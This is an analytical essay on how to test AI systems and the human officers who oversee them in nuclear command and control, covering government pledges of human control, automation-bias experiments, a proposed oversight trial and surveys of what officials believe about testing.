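In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for warheads jointly write a standard framework for assessing the risks of AI before it is integrated into nuclear command and control. It also wanted the Pentagon's AI specialists to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates decisions about the arsenal. The proposal is mainly about who must carry out the assessment and how the result reaches the people who approve a programme.

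The Institute for Security and Technology, which published Saltini and colleagues' account of NC3, starts with the command system and looks at what AI might do at each stage. This work is still in progress. Cortino (2026) reports in *IST at STRATCOM* that the institute's staff discussed "emerging findings" with practitioners at Strategic Command's symposium that summer.

The institute's approach seems better for deciding what to test. A track classifier can report an attack that isn't happening, a network filter can block an order, and a language model can give bad advice, so one general score for "AI risk" would be little use. The federation's proposal is better for making sure somebody does the testing. A programme could combine them by requiring a separate assessment for each function and giving one named body the authority to reject it.

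Jin and Kapusta (2025), who work for the Defense Department and the research organisation MITRE, offer a possible format in their framework for assuring military AI. The framework uses claims-based assurance, in which a programme states its claims about a system and attaches the evidence for each one. It is meant to help the military field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. For the track classifier, one claim might be that it raises at most one false alarm in ten years. The programme would then have to provide 30 years of suitable data or state which assumption it was relying on instead.

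## Testing the people who authorise a launch

The earlier calculation assumed that officers would catch 99 of every 100 false orders, which cut the necessary testing of launch software from 3,000 years to 30. Governments make a similar assumption when they promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state appears to have published a measurement of how often those humans would catch a machine's error.

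### Five jobs between a warning and a launch

In the American system, at least five jobs lie between a warning and a launch, although the phrase "human in the loop" suggests one person. People in different jobs can check very different things.

| Job | Who does it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the warning | Duty officers at the command centres | Whether the sensors agree and the reported attack makes sense |
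| Advising | Senior commanders | Whether the assessment is convincing, and which options suit it |
| Ordering | The president | Whether the advice is convincing |
| Authenticating | The crew that receives the order | Whether the codes are valid |
| Carrying out | The same crew | Whether the equipment responds correctly |

Normally, only the duty officers work closely with the evidence of an attack. The president, who has the most authority, sees the least of that evidence. The crew checks that an order is genuine, but not whether it is justified.

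Suppose one program combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports 200 missiles. The duty officer sees two sensors that seem to agree, because the program has already reconciled them. The commanders hear that both sensors confirm an attack. The president chooses from options that other software calculated from the same 200 missiles, and the crew correctly finds that the order is authentic. Humans have made every decision and done every job properly, but nobody has had a second account of events to compare with the first. This is a common-cause failure in which the redundant parts are people instead of equipment. In June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's false messages with data directly from the sensors. The number of independent sources people can consult therefore matters more than the number of people in the chain.

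Dependence on a machine can also begin long before a crisis. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball warned that faster operations may weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the decisions based on them. A president who picks one of three options has full authority over the choice, but whoever or whatever drafted the list decided what to leave out. Kimball also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. It is unclear from that statement whether any nuclear warning or option depends on AI.

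### What governments have promised

In one sentence of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, the United States first formally committed to keeping a human involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France committed the same year to "human control and involvement" in the actions that inform and execute their own decisions about using nuclear weapons.

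Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that he proposed a public statement in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. If so, the people who approved it probably hadn't worked out how to test compliance. The White House has since rescinded the memorandum whose framework repeated the promise, so it is unclear how far the sentence still guides American policy. Section 1638 still protects human action in carrying out a president's decision.

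The United States and China took a narrower position on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, only evidence that both countries had the same intent. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks, called it a valuable first step. Both views seem right, because China rarely makes commitments about nuclear policy, but this one contains no procedure for carrying it out.

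Russia has made no comparable public pledge. It also voted against UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which Mexico proposed, quotes the American–Chinese and British–French wording but mentions nothing similar from Russia.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted no. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, and so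 must India and Pakistan if the paper counts them as nuclear weapons states.

A vote against the resolution is weak evidence that a state wants machines to launch its weapons, since three of the opponents had already promised human control. The resolution goes further than their promises in some respects. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and voluntarily report them to international forums. The nuclear subject also seems to have reduced support. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, the draft passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, while a broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, even when they use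 the word "demands".

Diplomats made little further progress in 2026. The review conference of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In October an Indian representative told the disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This is a useful statement from a nuclear-armed state, but it endorses a principle without setting a procedure.

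PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine stayed away from the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

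### What the promises leave open

The American–Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could fully automate its warning system, give its leader a false account of an attack, and still keep to the statement as long as the leader gave the order. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

But the 2022 wording doesn't define what the human has to do. McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as a ban on AI throughout the command system, and he expects AI to improve early warning. His reading fits the text, which requires a human for critical actions but doesn't forbid help from a machine. An officer who clicks "confirm" on every alert within five seconds might therefore satisfy the pledge.

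None of the texts specifies when the human has to exercise control, either. Under these texts, as under the American surety standards, a government could claim that switching on an automated launch system counted as the human decision. The resolution comes closest to settling the question. It urges states to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, but it doesn't specify whether a person who switches a system on has initiated the decision.

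The resolution mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but describes it as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. The bias that matters most here is in the people who read the output. Better data wouldn't remove it and might make it worse, because people check a machine less when it is usually right. A separate declaration on military AI in general, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, deals with the problem more directly by calling for training to reduce automation bias.

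A testable pledge would have to be much more specific. For example, a state might promise that its duty officers can always see data from two sensors before any program combines them, that no alert reaches the leader until an officer has examined those data, and that officers catch a stated share of false alarms in regular trials. A summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

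Outsiders would still struggle to check compliance. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but not the program that interprets a radar signal or the officer who reads the result. Vaddi notes that countries keep secret how they are adding AI to their militaries. They have good reasons for secrecy, since an inspector who learned how a warning program recognises missiles would also learn how to fool it. A state could also install different software the day after an inspection.

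Even complete access to the code wouldn't show whether officers examine alerts before approving them, because officers in one country could examine every alert while those in another, using the same program, approve them all. States could perhaps exchange their methods for testing officers, or let foreign observers watch a trial that uses invented data. These steps would show that a state takes the problem seriously, but not that its officers behave the same way during routine duty.

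### Experiments on automation bias

The best public experiments on military automation bias use pictures of aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Participants identified aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser.

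People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more prone to automation bias than no course. People's use of the advice also depended on their trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

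Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant did five practice rounds and then ten scored ones:

1. The participant saw an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail.
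2. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.
3. The participant kept or changed the first answer. The recommendation was right in some rounds and wrong in others, at random.

The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The 95% ranges (roughly 4–12% and 15–21%) don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, although the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total.

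West Point's training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't establish that because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were American volunteers and mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and had more women. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77% correct against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and other factors, but no adjustment can account for every difference between the groups.

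The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure probably overstates their distrust. The paper describes the count as limited to advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the count includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was correct and who kept it when the AI's advice matched, and to record them as rejecting that advice.

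Cadets trusted an adviser more when it was described as extensively tested, which may be the most important result for testing nuclear command systems. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets' extra trust, which would be sensible in ordinary life, was based only on the description.

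Nuclear certification is also a label of this kind. Officers who know that a warning program has passed years of tests will probably question it less, so its remaining errors may be harder to catch. The program still needs as much testing, but the officers should be tested again once they know it has passed.

### From aircraft to missile warnings

The experiments are closest to the duty officer's job, but the resemblance is limited. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task for relatively junior military personnel and contrasted them with elites working in the White House. A president judges an account that other people have already assessed, rather than identifying objects on a screen, and may have to choose between waiting and ordering an attack that would kill millions.

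Participants in the easier rounds could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. A duty officer often can't, because the sensor data are incomplete and the enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors. The harder rounds, which completely hid one of the three features, are a better comparison, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their accuracy analysis because participants had no way to verify the advice.

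The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, as when staff in a warning centre accept a false alarm. It didn't test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when staff overlook a real attack that the software missed. The results therefore provide some evidence about negative control but almost none about positive control.

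The percentages shouldn't be used to calculate nuclear risk. A cadet who spends about 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit feels none of a duty officer's fear or fatigue, and works alone, while duty officers can talk to each other. But duty officers probably also differ widely in how readily they accept wrong advice, depending partly on their background, and a description of past testing can probably change how readily they accept it. Testers can measure each of these effects.

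Organisations can also cause the same mistakes, even when the individual officer is unbiased. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures may instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification functions of the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, established practice had favoured the automatic settings. A test of human oversight therefore has to use the procedures that officers would follow in service.

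### A test of human authorisation

A realistic test would have serving officers work in their normal teams on a copy of the warning system that has no connection to the live one. Testers would write many scenarios in advance and assign them to teams at random.

Some of the test warnings would come from simulated attacks, some from harmless events or broken equipment, and some from data that support no firm conclusion. Because neither "attack" nor "no attack" is a correct answer in an ambiguous case, testers would score whether the team recognised the uncertainty, looked for other evidence and told the commanders about it.

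To measure how the machine's advice affects officers, testers would prepare two versions of each scenario. One team would see only the sensor data, and another would see the same data with the machine's conclusion. That conclusion would sometimes be wrong, either reporting an attack that wasn't happening or missing a real one. Without the sensor-only version, testers couldn't tell whether officers had missed an error because the machine misled them or because the case was hard. Suppose officers recognised 70% of false alarms without the machine's conclusion, but only 45% when it wrongly reported an attack. The advice would have reduced the share of false alarms they recognised by more than a third.

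Tests should give officers only as much time as a real attack would. By General Korobushin's figures, Soviet radar would have confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before impact, and everyone from the duty officer to the leader would have had to share that time. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave less time. Testers should run the same scenario with different time limits, because time pressure makes automation bias more likely. The results would show how much warning officers need for their checks to be useful, and designers could make that a requirement.

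The main measure is the share of machine errors that officers catch before the deadline. Testers must also report the share of correct warnings that officers wrongly reject, because a team could catch every false alarm by disbelieving every alert, including warnings of real attacks. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

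The same trials could compare displays. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs make users check the machine's output for themselves, while overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. One display might show the machine's conclusion at once, and another only after the officer had recorded a first judgement. The second would take longer but would preserve a judgement that the machine hadn't influenced.

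### When errors are rare

A trial in which the automated aid errs often is efficient, but it may greatly overstate how well people would perform in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The following hypothetical example shows only how much this could matter.

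Suppose testers give officers 200 warnings, and the machine is wrong in 100 of them. The officers soon learn to be suspicious and catch 80 of the errors. In service the machine is nearly always right. The officers relax, and they catch only 40% of its errors. If the machine produces ten false warnings in a decade, the number that get past the officers is:

- at the rate measured in the trial, 10 × 0.20 = 2;
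- at the rate in service, 10 × 0.60 = 6.

Officials who relied on the trial would expect a third of the true number.

This also means that improving the machine can make the whole system worse. Suppose a machine produces ten false warnings a decade, which is enough to keep the officers alert, and they catch eight. Engineers then halve the false warnings to five. If the officers relax and catch only 40%, three get through instead of two. At that catch rate, the engineers would have to eliminate more than two-thirds of the original false warnings to make the system safer than it was before.

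The amount of software testing needed to meet the earlier target of one false launch order in 1,000 years depends on how many false orders officers catch. If they catch 80%, the software may produce one every 200 years, and testers need 600 years without one to support that claim. If they catch 40%, the software may produce one only every 600 years, and testers need 1,800 years without one. Human oversight would still help, but far less than if officers caught the assumed 99%.

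Testers could try to measure the lower rate directly by making errors as rare as they are in service, but this would take many hours of testing. If one warning in 200 were wrong, officers would have to process 20,000 warnings to encounter 100 wrong ones. At 20 minutes each, that is nearly 6,700 hours, or about 1,100 six-hour days. Even then, an observed rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

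A cheaper method would be to hide one error in several months of ordinary simulator training for each of 100 teams. This would also produce 100 observations, each from people who have had time to get used to a reliable machine. But teams talk to each other, and once a few had discovered the hidden error, the rest would start looking for theirs.

### Exercises, presidents and refusals

Participants usually know that they are in an exercise. They may expect tricks and check the machine more carefully than usual, which would make human oversight look better than it is. They also know that nobody will die. Real fear might make an officer more cautious, or more likely to follow the machine because there seems to be no time to question its output. Testers can't determine the size of fear's effect, or even be sure of its direction, by running more exercises of the same kind.

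Testing officers without warning would help, but the most realistic way to do it is also the most dangerous. If testers showed a false attack on a live console without telling the officer, they would deliberately recreate the NORAD false alarm of November 1979. Other command posts or another country might react. Unannounced tests therefore belong on isolated simulators, where officers may not expect the test but know that the missiles aren't real.

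Presidents seldom take part in nuclear exercises, and officials usually play the role, so testers know least about the judgement of the only person in the chain with authority to order a launch. An exercise with a stand-in can show whether the call connects and the codes work, but not how a particular president would respond to a warning in the middle of the night. The military can also retrain or remove an officer who keeps accepting false alarms, but testers cannot disqualify a president, because voters choose who holds the office.

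Testers have more scope to test the briefing than to test the president. They could give the same short briefing to 30 former officials and ask each which sensors had detected the attack, whether those sensors were independent, and how likely the warning was to be false. If most couldn't answer, the briefing would need rewriting whoever was in office. They could also give half the group a briefing that gave the machine's confidence as a single percentage, and the other half a version that also explained what the percentage left out.

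Refusals are the hardest results to score. Petrov reported a warning as a false alarm in 1983 when he was only about half certain, and the same report during a real attack would have looked like a disastrous failure of duty. If testers score only the outcome, an officer who guesses luckily will score better than one whose reasonable doubts prove wrong. Testers should instead ask officers to record their reasons before anyone reveals whether the warning was false, then have judges who also don't know decide whether the evidence supported those reasons.

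The right standard also depends on the job. A duty officer is supposed to doubt the data. A crew member who questions whether a code is valid is also doing the job, but one who accepts the code and refuses to launch because the war seems unjustified is disobeying an order. An observer would see both crew members receive a message and fail to launch, and crew timing tests count both as failures.

Officers will learn to accept whatever the machine reports if commanders treat every refusal in an exercise as disobedience, but praising every refusal may weaken positive control. As a compromise, commanders could give each job a short list of permitted reasons to stop, such as two sensors that disagree or a code that fails its check, and test whether officers use them when they should. The list would make refusals easier to judge, but it would work only for errors foreseen when it was written. Petrov's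 reasons included a general distrust of a new system, which few military organisations would list as a permitted reason.

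## What officials believe about the adequacy of testing

The officials who decide when a launch-related system has had enough testing have usually not run any of the tests. Ministers, legislators and senior officers approve these systems, fund them and defend them in public. If they think the testing is better than it is, a state may field a system that its own test engineers would have held back.

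Many officials have said publicly that nuclear command systems work or that people will stay in control of them, but very few have said what they think of the testing. Believing that a system works is different from believing that it was tested well. An official may believe a system works only because it has never gone wrong. Good testing may show that a system doesn't work, and a system may work even if hardly anyone tested it. An official may also reassure the public without expressing either belief.

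*Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz's study of automated nuclear threats, suggests that policymakers trust testing more than the public does.

### The Estonia experiments

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

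In one version of the threat, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that AI will automatically launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support Britain in crossing the line.

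Schwartz and Horowitz put these questions to 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. They told the September respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, but removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let someone override the computer. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

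| Question | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About nine points lower |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

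In the September sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. The MPs backed down even though they did not find the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unusual threat.

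Schwartz and Horowitz read the public's answers to the accident question as a sign that people trust the technology less than they trust a process with humans in it. They suggest that the MPs' answers may reflect greater belief in the tests a country would run before deploying such a system. Leaders may therefore be slightly less hesitant to adopt one than some people expect, they add.

### What 117 MPs could show

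In an earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), MPs on average put the chance of accidental nuclear use at 26.3% when people controlled the weapons and 28.2% when a computer did. The draft reports a difference of 1.61 points, slightly less than the gap between those averages, probably because a few MPs answered the question for only one version.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that MPs thought the two risks were equal. Working out how large a difference the survey could have missed requires the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from sample to sample. The draft's table doesn't give standard errors, so readers have to work them out from the stars that mark significant results.

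A result earns its first star at the 10% significance level, which in a sample this size means that it is at least 1.66 times its standard error. The difference of 1.61 points has no star, so its standard error must be at least 0.97 points. The 95% range around the result therefore extends to at least:

1.61 + 1.98 × 0.97 ≈ 3.5 points.

The survey is thus compatible with MPs believing that automation makes an accident 3.5 points likelier, and perhaps more than that.

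Other results in the same table suggest how much more. All the MPs first read a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. They then rated nuclear use 3.62 points likelier when Putin made an explicit threat under human control, and 4.45 points likelier when he made an automated one. Both results were significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which implies standard errors between about 1.4 and 2.3 points. A survey has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference 2.8 times its standard error. If the accident question was about as precise, the MPs' survey could reliably have detected a difference of roughly four to six points. (The upper figure would be about seven and a half if the stars came from one-sided tests, which the table's note leaves unclear.)

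All of these figures are well below the public's 13 points. For a true difference of 13 points to be compatible with the MPs' answers, the standard error would have to be about 5.8 points. With 117 MPs, that would require nearly four in ten to change their answers from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, between versions, or even more of them to make smaller changes, which is hard to believe. The survey therefore shows that MPs saw a much smaller difference than the public did, though it was too small to show that they saw none.

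### Trust in testing and other explanations

Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask about testing, and their scenario did not mention any. The system in the scenario was also Russian, and an MP who trusted British test engineers would have no obvious reason to trust Russian ones, whose results are almost entirely secret.

The MPs do not seem to have trusted the tests. They put the chance of accidental nuclear use at 28.2%, which would be far too high for a system that had passed serious testing. They thought human control was almost as dangerous, which may mean they trusted the computer, but it is at least as likely that they distrusted Putin and his officers. Some may also have used a figure like 25% to mean "unlikely" without thinking hard about the number.

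The question about crossing the red line is a better check on the explanation. MPs who believed that testers had proved the system would work as intended should have expected it to launch when NATO crossed the line, because that was its purpose and the intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was on. They should have thought nuclear use much more likely with automation, but the MPs put the chance at 39.1%, compared with 38.5% when people kept control. Perhaps they thought that Putin was bluffing, that he would switch the system off in time, or that it would not work. Only the last reason concerns testing, and it implies distrust.

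In general, MPs also changed their answers less than the public did. In the September sample of the public, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after a vague threat to 56% after an explicit one, while the MPs' average estimate rose by about four points. A share and an average aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests many MPs had firm views about Russia before the survey. If so, they might have given similar answers about accidents whatever they thought of testing.

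The design may have contributed. Each member of the public read only one explicit threat, but each MP read both, in random order. Some MPs may have repeated their earlier answer to avoid seeming inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this concern and cite research that found the two designs usually give similar results. Reading both versions could also have made the MPs' answers differ more, by drawing attention to the computer.

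Schwartz and Horowitz could check this by comparing only MPs' answers to the first explicit threat each of them read, which would divide the sample into groups of 58 and 59. But if individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a plausible guess, that comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, so it might miss an effect as large as the public's.

The change in wording is a poor explanation, because the February sample read the same threats as the MPs and still thought accidents were more likely with automation. The MPs answered eight months later and through a different survey company, which could have had some effect, but probably not much.

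The simplest reading of the survey is that MPs thought a nuclear accident fairly likely in such a crisis whether a person or a computer was in charge. Trust in testing might also explain their answers, but Schwartz and Horowitz offered it only as a possibility. The survey is therefore not good evidence that policymakers think nuclear systems are adequately tested.

### Experts and senior officers

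Limited evidence suggests that nuclear policy experts are no less worried about automation than the public, so knowing more does not seem to make people trust testing. Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt published a survey of 85 experts from around the world in 2021. Schwartz and Horowitz report that a large majority of those experts believed that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

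This result doesn't measure confidence in testing either. Escalation can be inadvertent even when every machine works as designed, for example if one side's warning system accurately detects an exercise but its leaders misread the purpose. An expert could therefore think testing was excellent and still expect AI to increase the risk. An expert could also expect the risk to rise but remain very small.

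The best evidence on military officers comes from an experiment on how much they trust AI, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the people from whom the US military chooses its generals and admirals. The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

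The descriptions varied at random in nine ways: where the technology operated, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country used it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes people's answers on average.

Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology that shared control with a person. International regulation raised trust by about 0.10 compared with no regulation, almost as much as the 0.11 gained by going from moderate to maximum precision, although the descriptions did not explain what the regulator did. West Point cadets responded similarly when researchers merely described an adviser as extensively tested.

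The officers read about an army technology used in battle, in a scenario that did not mention nuclear weapons, attack warnings or advice to a president. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, arguing that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war. This may be true of their general attitudes, but an officer who accepts an occasional mistake from a supply program might accept none from a program that reports nuclear attacks.

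Prior testing was not one of the nine features. The officers were told how precise the technology was as a fact, so they had no reason to ask who had measured it or how, though that would matter a great deal in service. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% before trusting a strike system that no human was accountable for. By the 3/n rule, testers could support a claim of 95% with about 60 trials and no errors. A standard that sounds strict to an officer can be far too weak for nuclear warning. With a 5% error rate, a warning program that processed 1,000 harmless tracks a day would produce 50 false alarms a day.

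### What Strategic Command's leaders have said

General John Hyten, who led US Strategic Command, said in January 2019 that he was confident the nuclear command system worked but did not understand how or why. In testimony quoted by Hayes, he told senators that March that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, which he took as proof that the system was resilient, reliable and effective. He then admitted, "I really can't effectively explain that to you". He said this was because engineers had built the system 50 years earlier out of many different pathways, and that it would need replacing in about a decade.

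Hyten clearly believed the system worked, but he based this on his experience of using it, not on any test. His experience is some evidence, since staff use the network every day and would notice if it stopped working. But 27 months without a failure rules out only rates above about 1.3 failures a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. It is also evidence only about positive control in peacetime.

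Hyten's admission that he could not explain the system is worrying, because someone who knows only that a system has always worked has to assume that future conditions will resemble past ones. Knowing why it works would let them predict when it will stop working, for instance if an attack destroys a particular relay. Hayes thinks that commanders struggle to understand the system because it is a patchwork of more than 200 separate systems with no common operating system or programming language. This explains Hyten's difficulty well, though he was also arguing for a replacement and had some reason to emphasise how old and obscure the network was.

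Hayes attributes a similar view to General Kevin Chilton, who led the command from 2007 to 2011. In a 2023 interview, Chilton said he did not have enough current information to assess the network's robustness. This seems quite different from Hyten's puzzlement, because Chilton had left the command 12 years earlier and was declining to judge a system he no longer knew. His answer is sensible, but it is not evidence that the system is weak or was badly tested.

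In calling for AI that supports decisions but leaves them to humans, General Anthony Cotton did not say how anyone would test it. In November 2024 he told an audience in Washington that he would like to offer a president options within a couple of minutes, not a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He also assured them that the command did not have, and never would have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

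Preparing an option in two minutes instead of two hours is an improvement only if the faster option is about as sound. Testers could give planners and software the same crises and have independent officers judge the options without knowing which came from the software. Cotton may have had such tests in mind, but his promise that a human will decide doesn't depend on them.

At a 2025 Air Force conference, also reported by TWZ, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force said that "robust testing, validation" and oversight could reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command. Her remark is about what testing could do in future, so it doesn't show that she thought existing tests were adequate. At the same conference, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said people shouldn't worry about machines launching weapons, because the president would always make the decision. This public reassurance doesn't address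 whether the president would have accurate information.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the safest route for a message from the president to the forces, because no human operator could tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop in case the AI's data were corrupted, to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right." These two aims seem hard to reconcile, because an operator who can't tell which routes are safe can't check the AI's choice of route. The operator might still be able to check that the message itself is correct.

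Admiral Richard Correll, the current commander, has continued Cotton's emphasis on technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him saying that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have a profound and possibly existential advantage. He wanted new tools to move beyond demonstrations and become capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without," and he wanted AI to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Puresource News, apparently a news aggregator, quotes him as promising to be "very deliberate" about technology for nuclear forces and to keep a human in the loop.

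Correll's remarks are in tension, because a race to be first rewards a country for fielding systems early, while deliberate adoption may require years of trials. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll, at the command's annual symposium, described integrating AI at the same time as replacing American nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers and modernising the command network. With so many programmes competing for money, engineers and test ranges, testing could easily suffer. A commander's refusal to deploy without a tool is also weak evidence of its quality, because people can come to depend on a tool that nobody has tested well.

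Commanders know far more about these systems than legislators do, but they are not free to say everything they think. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll described the job as including both responsibility for nuclear command and control and deterring attacks with a "credible" force. A commander who called the tests inadequate might lead an enemy to doubt that the United States could retaliate. One would therefore expect commanders to express confidence in public whether the private test reports were good or bad. An admission of weakness, like Hyten's, is more informative because it could weaken deterrence, although a commander who wants money for a replacement also has a reason to make one.

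### Questions that would measure belief in testing

A survey could measure confidence in testing directly. It would have to name a particular system and country, because an official may trust British tests of a warning program and distrust Russian tests of a launch system. It would also have to ask about the tests separately from the system's performance. For British MPs, the questions might begin: "Suppose that Britain has just put into service a computer program that warns of missile attacks." They could continue:

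1. Have you read the results of tests on a program like this, or has anyone briefed you on them?
2. How likely is it that testers did each of these things before the program entered service: ran it beside the existing system for at least a year, had people who did not build it check it, gave it harmless events that look like attacks, and measured how often officers caught its mistakes?
3. Suppose the program has a fault that causes a false alarm about once in ten years. If testers run it for one year, how likely are they to see a false alarm?
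4. How likely is the program to report an attack that isn't happening in the next ten years?
5. Would you consider the testing sufficient for the program to advise an officer? Would you consider it sufficient for the program to launch weapons without further human action?

The second question measures what people think testers did, and the fourth measures whether they think the program works. An MP who expects no false alarms but does not know what the tests involved trusts the program, not its testing. The fifth shows whether people demand more evidence as a system gains authority.

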